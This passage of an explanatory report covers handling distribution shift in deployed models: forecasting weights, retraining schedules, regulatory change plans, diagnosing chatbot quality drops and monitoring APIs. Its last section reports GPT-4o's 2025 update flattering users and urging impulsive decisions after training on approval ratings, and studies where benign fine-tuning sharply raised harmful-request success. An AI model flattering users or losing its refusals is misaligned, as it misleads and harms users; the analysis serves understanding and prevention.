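4. An encoder compresses the resulting weights and passes them, with the memory, to the recurrent network, which generates weights for the next period. Repeat until the last period.
5. At each step, add a fraction of the weights from the previous few periods, so that the system doesn't forget them.
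6. After the last period, run the recurrent network once more without any data. The decoded weights are the model for the coming period.

The table shows the error rate in the first unseen period for three of the classification tasks.

| Task | Trained on all past data | Trained on the latest period | DRAIN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two rotating clouds of points | 22.4% | 14.9% | 3.2% |
| Electricity market | 23.0% | 25.8% | 12.7% |
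| Popularity of online news | 33.8% | 36.0% | 38.3% |

In the first task, the boundary between the classes turns by a regular amount each period, which is ideal for extrapolation. Removing step 5 raised the error on this task to 7.1%. Plain training on all the data performed best on the news task, which Bai and colleagues attribute to the lack of strong drift in that dataset. When little is changing, a method that extrapolates trends can extrapolate noise instead.

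### Comparisons with plain training

Artificial rotations are easier to predict than most real changes. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) assembled five dated, real datasets covering six tasks. They trained models on earlier years and tested them on later ones, comparing plain training with 12 methods from research on learning in sequence, finding relations that hold across environments, learning without labels and averaging models.

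| Task | Plain training, same years | Plain training, later years | Best method, later years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender from school portraits | 98.0% | 79.5% | 84.3% |
| Land use from satellite images | 58.1% | 54.1% | 54.1% (plain training) |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0% | 61.3% | 66.4% |
| Death in hospital (AUROC) | 0.909 | 0.729 | 0.780 |
| Topic of a news headline | 79.4% | 70.4% | 71.2% |
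| Field of a research paper | 53.8% | 45.9% | 50.4% |

Performance fell in every task, and no method consistently beat plain training. The last column makes the alternatives look better than they would in practice, because the winners were picked after the test. An operator would have had to choose one method beforehand, and five different methods share the six wins.

None of the 13 methods forecasts future weights as DRAIN does. Later studies tested such methods on the same datasets, with mixed results. One method, gradient interpolation, trains a network so that its outputs stay accurate when projected a short way forward in time. Liu, Miller and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging*. It averaged 96.4% accuracy on later school portraits, against 88.5% for plain training, but only 50.8% on later satellite images, against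 59.8% for plain training.

Their own method makes a more modest forecast. It trains one base model on all periods and fine-tunes a copy for each period. It then averages the copies' weights, giving more influence to the copies it predicts will be closest to the future one. This reached 62.5% on the satellite images, compared with 60.8% for an averaging method that ignores time, so over a third of the 2.7-point gain over plain training could come from averaging alone.

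Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, are more sceptical. They tested methods on language modelling, news summarisation and four of the Wild-Time datasets, and allowed no future data even for choosing settings. None consistently beat the most recent model. Their extrapolation method continues the last change in a straight line:

new weights = latest weights + α × (latest weights − previous weights).

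Setting α to 0 keeps the latest model, and setting it to 1 repeats the last change in full. To find out why the method did badly, one diagnostic test used future data to choose α. The best value was often below 1 and sometimes negative, in which case a step back towards the older weights would have worked better than a step forward. The best value also fluctuated over time, so past values were a poor guide.

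Extrapolating weights is difficult partly because different sets of weights can compute the same function. If a developer trains a network separately on each year's data, the difference between two years' weights may reflect little more than random starting points. Starting each year's training from the previous year's weights reduces this problem, and it improved every method Madaan and colleagues tried. They didn't test networks like DRAIN, which they considered impractical for models of the size they used, so their negative result applies mainly to simpler forms of extrapolation.

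The newest method avoids some of that cost by forecasting far fewer numbers. Cai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization*, start from a large pretrained model with weights W and add a small update that depends on time, t:

W(t) = W + B F(t) A.

The matrices B and A are the same in every period. Only F(t), a small square matrix, changes, so the method, called LoTiC, only has to extrapolate F(t). For a language model with 66 million weights, LoTiC trains about 226,000 numbers, while applying DRAIN to the same kind of update requires training 116 million.

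LoTiC came first in 14 of 15 comparisons, the best result so far for this kind of forecasting. The table shows error rates in future periods for some of these comparisons.

| Task and model | Plain training | LoTiC |
|---|---|---|
| Rotating clouds, DistilBERT | 18.5% | 0.6% |
| School portraits, DINOv2-L | 12.5% | 6.1% |
| News topics, Qwen3 | 30.7% | 27.9% |
| News topics, LLaMA-3 | 19.3% | 19.0% |
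| Research fields, LLaMA-3 | 43.5% | 42.6% |

In the last row, fine-tuning the model on each period in turn did even better, with an error of 41.8%. The gains depend heavily on the kind of change. By default, LoTiC sets F(t) to a matrix exponential, exp(tM) with a learned matrix M, which can represent a steady rotation exactly. News has no such regular motion, and the gain for LLaMA-3 is about as small as the variation between training runs. The gains also depend on the form of F(t). On school portraits with a smaller model, the default gave an error of 9.3%, while a recurrent version gave 12.9%, not far below the 13.8% of an update that didn't change with time.

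### Changes that can and can't be extrapolated

Extrapolation works only when a pattern has already appeared in the data and will continue. Slow trends can be extrapolated at least a short time ahead, and seasonal patterns can be if the data cover several cycles. Suppose a clinic has data only from September to December, when the share of patients with influenza rose from 2% to 5%, one point a month. Extending that line would predict 9% in April, when the season is usually ending. Several years of records would show that the share rises and then falls each season.

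The first weeks of a pandemic show no such pattern. In the 24-hospital study of sepsis alerts, the alert rate was the same in the week of the first COVID-19 case as three weeks earlier, so any extrapolation would have predicted no change. Three weeks later it was 21%, up six points in a week. Extending that rise would have produced forecasts of 27% and 33% for the next two weeks. The actual rate was 23% in both, so assuming no further change would have been off by only two points. The most recent model is so hard to beat partly because a trend that has only just become visible may be about to end.

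Yao and colleagues left sudden shifts out of Wild-Time because models can extrapolate gradual ones more effectively. Even with gradual shifts, a model's error doesn't always grow with its age. Models trained on school portraits from before 1970 did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986.

Other changes cannot be seen in past data but are scheduled in advance. A hospital knows when it will switch record software, and a lender knows when a new regulation takes effect. The operator can prepare a test and a fallback for these changes without forecasting any weights.

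### A simple rule for timing

If developers can't train the future model today, the next best option is to decide when to replace the current one. Updating too often wastes money and risks introducing new errors, but waiting too long leaves an outdated model in use.

Suppose an update costs 36 units, including staff time, computing and testing. Just after an update the model has no excess loss, and the excess then grows by 2 units a week. Over T weeks it adds up to T² units (half of T × 2T). The average weekly cost is therefore

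36/T + T.

| Weeks between updates | Update cost per week | Excess loss per week | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | 3 | 15 |
| 4 | 9 | 4 | 13 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 9 | 4 | 9 | 13 |
| 12 | 3 | 12 | 15 |

The total is lowest at six weeks, where the two costs are equal. In general, if an update costs c and the weekly loss grows by g each week, the best interval is √(2c/g) weeks. A cheaper update justifies a shorter interval. If recalibration alone could remove the loss for 4 units, the operator should recalibrate every two weeks.

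The rule works reasonably well with rough estimates. If the loss really grows by 8 units a week, the best interval is three weeks, which costs 24 units a week, while keeping to six weeks costs 30. Underestimating the growth rate fourfold therefore raises the cost by only a quarter, and so does overestimating it fourfold.

Uncertainty about whether the world is changing at all matters more. Suppose the loss is equally likely to grow by 4 units a week or not to grow. The average growth is still 2, so six weeks remains the best fixed interval, with an expected cost of 12 units a week. An operator who knew which case applied would never update if the loss were not growing, and would update about every four weeks if it were, at a cost of 17 units a week. The expected cost would then be about 8.5, so monitoring that shows which case applies is worth up to 3.5 units a week.

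### Acting on a probable shift

A sudden shift breaks the assumption of steady growth, and the operator has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to act on. Katz (2026), in *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference*, proposes retraining when

P(shift) > cost of an unnecessary retraining / cost of staying with a stale model.

In Katz's example, retraining costs about $1,000 and a stale model loses $500 a day. If the shift is certain, retraining pays for itself when the model would otherwise stay stale for more than two days. If the model would stay stale for ten days, the potential loss is $5,000, so the operator should retrain once the probability of a shift exceeds 20%.

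The expected length of the shift therefore affects the decision. If conditions will return to normal after four days, the potential loss is $2,000 and the threshold rises to 50%, or higher if the operator would then have to pay for a second retraining to undo the first. Katz argues that an operator needn't know in advance whether a shift is temporary, because the evidence fades if conditions recover and accumulates if they don't. But in this case, waiting for that evidence costs $500 a day.

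The formula also assumes that retraining works. If retraining would remove only half the loss, the threshold doubles, and soon after a shift there may be too few new cases for it to do even that. Katz suggests fitting a small "shadow" model to recent data and comparing it with the deployed one. If the shadow model does much better, the world has probably changed. If both do badly, the cause may be a fault in the data or labels, which retraining won't fix.

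### Forecasting performance instead of weights

The operator can also forecast how accurate each possible model will be. This takes much less data than forecasting the model itself. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, measure the total cost of a schedule as

α × (number of retrainings) + (sum of the error rates in each period).

Here α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in one period wrong. Their method, UPF, works as follows:

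1. Train a model on each of several past periods and record its error rate in every later period.
2. Fit a simple regression that predicts the error rate from the training period, the test period, the gap between them and a measure of how far the data have shifted.
3. Attach a probability distribution to each prediction, to allow for error in the forecast.
4. Work out the distribution of total future cost if the operator retrains now, and if the operator keeps the current model.
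5. Compare the 95th percentiles of the two distributions and choose the lower. This favours the option whose bad outcomes are less bad.

The table gives results for a dataset on Australian electricity prices. ADWIN retrains whenever a statistical test detects a shift, and CARA is an earlier method that accounts for the cost of retraining. The last row shows the best schedule in hindsight.

| Method | Retrainings, α = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrainings, α = 0.1 | Total cost |
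|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% threshold) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| UPF | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Best in hindsight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

ADWIN doesn't take the cost of retraining into account, so it retrains too often when α is high and too rarely when α is low. UPF does adapt to the cost, but when α was low it still retrained less than half as often as it should have. Across a range of retraining costs, UPF had the lowest average total cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly won on the seventh, a dataset of flight delays. Some of UPF's wins were tiny, such as 0.1293 against 0.1294 on a dataset of restaurant reviews.

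Regol and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the number of retrainings in the best schedule. If each new model's error rate differs from its predecessor's by at most L on any period's data, that limit over T periods is T − √(α/L). With ten periods, an α of 1 and an L of one percentage point, the limit is 10 − √100, or zero, so the best schedule never retrains.

### Fixed schedules and triggered updates

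*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* compares four update policies on 1.35 million American loans. The original model learned from loans made before 2010. Under each policy, the model then predicted defaults on loans made each year from 2010 to 2018. The study assigns a penalty of 5 units to retraining and 1 to recalibration. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted and observed default rates.

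| Policy | AUROC | Calibration error | Brier score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0.608 | 0.035 | 0.147 | 0 |
| Recalibrate every year | 0.608 | 0.026 | 0.145 | 9 |
| Retrain every year on the last three years | 0.661 | 0.025 | 0.140 | 45 |
| Update when triggered | 0.641 | 0.032 | 0.143 | 12 |

The triggered policy does nothing while the inputs are stable, recalibrates after a moderate shift only if calibration has also become poor, and retrains after a severe shift. Over nine years it retrained once and recalibrated twice, yet it achieved about 60% of the AUROC improvement that yearly retraining did. Performance varied more from year to year with yearly recalibration than with no updates, probably because each recalibration also fitted some of the previous year's noise.

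The comparison favours the triggered policy because the researchers set its thresholds using the same years on which they tested it, which a lender in 2010 couldn't have done. Many of the outcomes used for each update would also have arrived too late, as in the lung-transplant study. The policy's reported cost of 12 units is odd, because one retraining and two recalibrations should cost 7. The extra 5 may be for the initial training, but then the static model's cost of 0 leaves out the same expense. The uncertainty ranges for year-to-year steadiness overlap for all four policies, so the data don't show which is steadiest.

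Hu, Rombouts and Wilms (2025), in *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms*, ran a more realistic test using demand data from a London delivery platform. The data covered 32 areas at 15-minute intervals from January 2019 to March 2021, including the start of the pandemic. Their system retrains the forecasting model when its recent errors differ significantly from those in a reference period, and it chooses a new reference period after each detected shift. It forecast demand more accurately than every alternative except daily retraining, which Hu and colleagues judged too expensive for any such platform. The system worked without anyone predicting the pandemic, but it could respond only after its forecasts had got worse. The platform also learns the true demand within minutes, an advantage that a hospital or lender lacks.

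Operators can let an algorithm learn the update policy by trial and error. Valli V and Ji (2026), in *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining*, did this for a model that predicts flight delays. The learned policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule. It also had a higher F1 score (0.21 against 0.17), a combined measure of how many alerts are right and how many delays the model catches. But about 17.5% of the flights were late, so a rule that called every flight late would score 0.30. None of the models beat that rule, so the experiment provides little evidence about when to update a useful model.

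### Approval before the update is needed

In regulated fields, getting an update approved can cost more than the update itself. Suppose each update in the six-week example also needs an external review costing 108 units. The total cost is then 144 units per update, the best interval doubles to 12 weeks, and the average weekly cost doubles to 24. Patients or customers would be served by a stale model for longer, even if the operator followed the rule perfectly. Regulators can reduce this cost by reviewing a plan for future updates once, in advance.

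The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does this for medical devices through *predetermined change control plans*. Normally, a manufacturer needs a new authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA explicit power to authorise a plan along with the device, so that the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without another submission. The FDA's final guidance on plans for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, recommends three parts:

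- **A description of the modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether they will be automatic or manual and whether they will apply to every device or differ between sites.
- **A modification protocol.** This sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against fixed acceptance criteria and release the update to users.
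- **An impact assessment.** This weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes in combination, and explains how the protocol controls the risks.

A 2019 FDA discussion paper includes an example of software that monitors intensive-care patients and sounds an alarm when their condition becomes unstable. The manufacturer plans to retrain it on new data to reduce false alarms without missing more true cases. A plan for this might require the new version to catch at least as many unstable patients as the old one on a separate test set, both overall and in each age group. The manufacturer can release the new version if it passes; otherwise, the old one stays in use. A claim that the software can also predict instability 15 minutes before it begins would go beyond the plan and need a new review.

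Such a plan has to describe the update in advance, but not necessarily the event that prompts it. A manufacturer with permission to retrain on recent patients could do so after a gradual change in the population or the arrival of a new treatment, as long as the new model meets the agreed criteria. But an unexpected event could make those criteria unsuitable. For example, a test set collected before a pandemic would give high scores to a model that performs well on patients the hospital no longer sees.

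The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems, a category that includes credit scoring and many medical devices. Before selling such a system, its provider must check it against the Act's requirements in a conformity assessment. A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. A change to such a system or its performance doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The documentation must also explain how the system will continue to meet the requirements as it changes.

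A lender that retrains its credit model every year could therefore describe the retraining schedule, the data and the acceptable range of performance before release. The review is less independent than the FDA's, because the Act lets providers of credit-scoring systems do their own conformity assessments. An outside body assesses medical devices in the high-risk category.

Article 15 also requires developers of systems that keep learning to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs will influence the inputs for future operations. The hospital whose treatment decisions distorted its own retraining data shows why a schedule and an accuracy target may not be enough.

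As passed in 2024, the Act was to apply these rules from August 2026 to high-risk uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2027 to AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest.

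## Telling a service fault from changed use in language models

Suppose the share of requests that a company's chatbot refuses rises from 2% to 6% in a month. Users may have started to ask for different things, or something in the service may have changed. A hospital that uses a predictive model could largely settle a similar question by comparing the model's predictions with what later happened to patients. A chatbot's operator seldom has a record of outcomes to compare against, because many requests have no single right answer and few users report whether their answer was good.

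A language model's output also depends on things other than its weights and the user's message. The provider usually adds a system prompt (a set of standing instructions) and sets the temperature, which controls how randomly the model picks each successive token (a word or part of a word). *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) adds retrieved documents, stored memories, tools and the routing of requests between models to this list. An error in any of these is a service fault, but to users it looks as if the model has got worse.

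### Running both versions on both sets of prompts

The basic test is to run both the old and new versions of the service on two random samples of prompts, one from before the rise and one from after it. "Version" here means everything on the provider's side, including the system prompt and the software. Suppose the refusal rates are as follows.

| | Old prompts | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2% | 5% |
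| New version | 2.5% | 6% |

Changing only the prompts adds 3 points (5 − 2), and changing only the version adds 0.5 (2.5 − 2). The total rise is 4 points, so the remaining 0.5 comes from the interaction between the two. The new version adds 1 point on the new prompts but 0.5 on the old ones, perhaps because it is more cautious about a subject users now raise more often. The Shapley value would split the interaction equally, giving 3.25 points to the prompts and 0.75 to the version.

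The operator can find out which part of the version caused the shift by swapping one component at a time, for example by running the new system prompt with the old weights. If the weights also differ between versions, the cause may be a harmful change made by training rather than a service fault.

Detecting a small interaction takes a large sample. With 10,000 prompts in each set and separate prompts for each version, the standard error of the interaction would be about 0.4 points, so a result of 0.5 points could easily be chance. Running both versions on the same prompts reduces the error, because only the prompts on which their results differ add noise. If they differ on 0.7% of the old prompts and 1.4% of the new ones, the standard error falls to about 0.14 points.

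The new model version may also have changed the prompts people send. When the chatbot refuses a request, people often reword it and try again, and each retry counts as a new prompt. Sampling only the first message of each conversation removes much of this effect.

### What the test requires and what it leaves open

The operator's logs already contain two of the four rates, those for the old version on old prompts and the new version on new prompts. To measure the other two, the operator needs stored prompts and a working copy of the old version.

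An operator that stores prompts has to keep the whole input: the system prompt, the earlier messages, any retrieved documents and the settings. Much of this may be private, so the operator may have to limit the sample to users who agree, and they may not be typical. Stored conversations also contain the old version's replies, so a test on a later message shows how the new version continues from those replies, although its own earlier replies might have been different.

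Pinning a version means keeping the same weights, software and settings available to run. Providers often offer pinned versions, but customers have no practical way to check that nothing has changed, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. Pinned versions also expire, and a customer who notices a shift after the provider has withdrawn the old version can no longer measure the 5% in the table, and so can't tell whether the shift came from the prompts or the version.

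Even a complete table doesn't show which refusals were right. Suppose that of every 1,000 new prompts, the old version refuses 50 and the new one refuses 60. If the extra ten are requests for help with fraud, the new version is better, but if they are nurses' questions about drug doses, it is worse. Someone has to read a sample of both the refusals and the answers, because the model also answers some requests it should refuse. The operator can then use these judgements as labels in the methods for attributing a drop in performance.

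### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

An early and much-debated paper, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on the same prompts. These are some of the results for GPT-4.

| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Directly answers a sensitive question | 21.0% | 5.0% |
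| Answers an opinion-survey question | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Writes code that passes its tests as given | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| The same, after removing text around the code | 52.0% | 70.0% |

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?*, argued that the study showed a change in GPT-4's behaviour, not the loss of ability that many readers took it to prove. The last two rows support their argument for code. The June version wrote more correct programs than the March version, but it put formatting marks around the code that stopped the programs from running.

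The first draft of Chen and colleagues' study tested the models only on prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite", so neither was doing the arithmetic. But Chen and colleagues later used equal numbers of primes and composites, and the March version still scored 84%.

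Both results could be right. Narayanan and Kapoor left out composites with a factor below 30, which make up about 95% of the composites in the range tested. A model that spotted small factors and otherwise guessed "prime" would do badly on their test but well on one that included those composites. The June version had also stopped following the instruction to reason step by step, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4.

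Chen and colleagues chose the sensitive questions as ones that a model shouldn't answer directly, so the drop in the response rate on them is an improvement by that standard. There is no such standard for the opinion questions, so the drop on those can't be judged the same way. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that changed behaviour can harm users as much as lost ability can, because a program that expects bare code will break when it receives formatting marks.

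Any comparison of two model versions needs to check how much the answers vary when the same version is run twice. Chen and colleagues did this for GPT-3.5's answers to an opinion survey. Between the March and June versions, 27% of the answers changed, compared with 2.8% between two runs of the March version and 7.0% between two runs of the June version. Random variation therefore doesn't explain most of the 27%.

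### Three infrastructure bugs in 2025

OpenAI labelled the two versions of GPT-4, so Chen and colleagues knew what to compare. A service can also change while its label stays the same. In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain of worse answers. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) attributes the complaints to three overlapping bugs.

| Bug | Start | Models | Effect | Fix |
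|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Worse answers for 0.8% of requests, later up to 16% | 4 September, complete by 18 September |
| Wrong setting on Google's TPU chips | 25 August | Opus 4, Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4 | Stray Thai or Chinese characters, errors in code | 2 September |
| Compiler error on TPUs | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, Opus 3, possibly Sonnet 4 | The likeliest next token sometimes dropped | 4 to 12 September |

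The first bug sent some ordinary requests to servers set up for very long inputs. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers sent many more there, and the misrouted share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong server. The system tended to keep each user on the same server, so some people got a run of bad answers while others noticed nothing. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic the other two bugs affected.

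Claude picks each token at random from the most likely candidates, and the third bug was in the fast approximate method that found them. In December 2024, engineers noticed that the most likely token sometimes disappeared, because parts of the calculation used different numerical precision, and they added a workaround. In August 2025, they fixed the precision problem and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the error in the approximate method. That error appeared only with certain batch sizes and configurations, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time.

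Anthropic's tests missed all this partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Faults that affect few requests also barely change the average. Suppose requests sent to the wrong server were 10 percentage points less likely to get a good answer. If they made up 0.8% of traffic, the average would fall by only 0.08 points, and detecting that drop from a 90% success rate would take roughly 870,000 judged answers. If the operator recorded which server handled each request, about 70 answers from the wrong servers would be enough to detect the fault. A test that runs outside the live service might never reach those servers.

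User reports led to the investigation, but privacy rules limited Anthropic engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't submitted as feedback. The three bugs also produced different symptoms on different platforms, and nobody at first connected the surge in complaints on 29 August with that day's traffic change. Engineers eventually wrote a short program that reliably reproduced the compiler error, returning correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on TPUs. They reversed the change that had triggered this error for Haiku 3.5 first, then for Opus 3 when complaints about that model matched the bug. They never reproduced the error on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too, as a precaution.

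Anthropic first described two of the bugs publicly on 9 September, five weeks after the first one began, according to its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025). It then switched to an exact method for finding the most likely tokens, added a test for unexpected characters and promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the software commentator Mike Hearn, who objected that the plan relied on broader evaluations when small automated tests of the code seemed to be missing. The compiler error supports his objection, because a short program could expose that error.

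### Three product changes in 2026

Complaints about Claude Code rose again in March 2026. This time the causes were in the product built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes, none of which affected the API, the interface through which other companies' software uses Claude:

- **Less reasoning by default (4 March to 7 April).** Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long periods of reasoning made the program appear frozen. Its tests had shown slightly worse results and much shorter waits. Users could change the setting, but most kept the default.
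- **Lost reasoning (26 March to 10 April).** When a user returned after more than an hour, the program was meant to delete old reasoning once, to save cost and time. A bug made it delete reasoning at every later turn, so Claude repeated itself and lost track of why it had made earlier choices.
- **Shorter answers (16 to 20 April).** A new line in the system prompt limited text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

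Only the second was a bug in the ordinary sense. The others were deliberate settings that Anthropic later considered mistakes. Anthropic did not publish what share of traffic any of them affected, and the 3% is its only measurement of their effect on quality.

The lost-reasoning bug passed code reviews, automated tests and internal use. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week. Weeks of testing with too narrow a set of evaluations had found no problem with the word limits. Engineers found the effect by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations.

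These cases show how a version-by-prompt test can go wrong. Rerunning stored prompts through the API would have found nothing, because the faults were in Claude Code. Rerunning them through Claude Code without the hour's pause would still have missed the second fault, which depended on both the software version and how people used it. If more people had started leaving sessions idle, complaints would have risen with no further change to the software, and the old version would have handled the same sessions well.

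Anthropic now wants more of its staff to use the same build as the public. It also plans to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt on each model, and to gradually roll out changes that might reduce quality. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports criticism that the company had changed the prompt without telling users, although its published benchmark results came from an older prompt.

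Users also had evidence from their saved sessions. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had become more likely to edit code without reading it first. The pattern fits the faults that Anthropic found, though the postmortem doesn't confirm every claim in the analysis. Records of live use alone can't rule out a change in the tasks people set.

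An investigation can also find no single large fault. After complaints about OpenAI's programming tool Codex, *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found some smaller faults and a combination of "shifts in behavior over time". New features had encouraged some of these shifts. One such feature, compaction, condenses a long conversation so that it can continue. If people responded with longer sessions, changed use would explain part of the reported decline.

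### Detecting a changed version from outside

Customers can't inspect a provider's servers, but they can send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the outputs. Checking whether the answers are identical doesn't work, because a model's outputs vary even at a temperature of zero. Other people's requests in the same batch can slightly alter the calculation, and successive requests may run on different hardware.

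Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues treat this variation as noise. They send the single letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log-probabilities the service reports for the most likely tokens. They repeat this, average each token's log-probability in the old and new samples, and take the mean absolute difference between the two sets of averages. They then run a permutation test, shuffling the samples between the two groups to see how often chance alone gives a difference as large.

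The method could detect a single step of further training on small models. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for an earlier method that compares whole answers. Over four months, the team monitored 189 services and found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them to models with public weights. No provider confirmed any of these changes, so the number of false alarms is unknown. Only 23% of the services the team could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported log-probabilities.

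Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, avoid that requirement by looking for prompts where two tokens are almost exactly tied for first place. If the gap between their scores is δ and the temperature is T, the leading token's probability is

1/(1 + e^(−δ/T)).

A small change that moves δ from 0 to 0.05 raises this probability from 50% to 51% at a temperature of 1, but to 99% at 0.01. At the lower temperature, a few repeated requests can therefore reveal a change that would otherwise be almost undetectable. The method costs about a thirtieth as much as others that use only the output text.

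A third approach compares the content of the answers. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, send 800 short requests every few hours and convert each answer into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text. For each prompt they calculate the energy distance between old answers X and new answers Y:

2E‖X − Y‖ − E‖X − X′‖ − E‖Y − Y′‖.

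The energy distance is twice the average distance between the two groups, minus the average distance within each group. It is zero when the two distributions match. The team sums the distances over all prompts, runs a permutation test, and accumulates the evidence with a betting-based sequential test so that constant checking doesn't multiply false alarms.

In trials, the monitor detected a new model, new serving software and lower numerical precision at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a change in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In live use, it flagged a service run by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched hardware after a machine failed. The model's weights may well not have changed.

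Because the prompts are fixed, an alarm from any of these methods suggests a change on the provider's side rather than in how the model is used. It doesn't show whether the weights, the software or the hardware changed, or whether the answers got worse. The absence of an alarm is harder to interpret. A monitor that queried Claude through the API in spring 2026 would have had nothing to detect, and a customer who trusted it might have blamed Claude Code's decline on the users.

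## How updates alter aligned behaviour

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to the weights of GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. The update made the model sycophantic, and it flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive decisions. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

### User approval as a reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains these updates. The model first learns from examples of good answers. Then, in reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals cover things such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer, and their relative weights shape what the model learns.

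The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user approval more weight in training can lead a model to flatter users, even if the primary signal still scores frank answers higher. Suppose the primary signal gives a frank answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user approval gives them 0.5 and 0.8. If approval has a tenth of the total weight, the frank answer scores higher overall, by 0.77 to 0.62. If approval has half the weight, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.70 to 0.65.

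OpenAI's checks before release gave conflicting evidence. Offline tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the hands-on testing didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, because some testers worried more about the new tone and style. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

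The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, which measure much the same thing as the reward. If users tend to approve of flattery, a model trained on their approval will also do well in a trial that measures approval. A larger trial would reduce random error but not this bias.

A thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when they read it. OpenAI's first statement on the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, concedes that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. A model can therefore adapt successfully to its feedback while moving away from what its developers want.

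### Why harmless training can weaken refusals

Updates can damage aligned behaviour even when nobody rewards the wrong behaviour. Companies often take an aligned model, one trained to follow intended values and rules, and fine-tune it on examples from their own field. In 2023 Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken it too.

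Fine-tuning on mathematics problems rewards correct solutions. Unless the developer adds something to protect refusals, nothing in the training stops a weight change that improves the solutions and also makes the model more willing to help with a crime. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports this effect in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3.1-8B, whose refusals became substantially weaker after training on school mathematics alone. (The number before the "B" gives a model's size in billions of weights.)

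*When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers unsafely. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless instructions raised this rate from 6% to 75% for LLaMA-3.1-8B and from 7% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. The training was harsh enough to cut LLaMA's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 69% to 55%. But Qwen lost less than five points on that test, so a general loss of ability can't explain most of the rise in its attack success rate.

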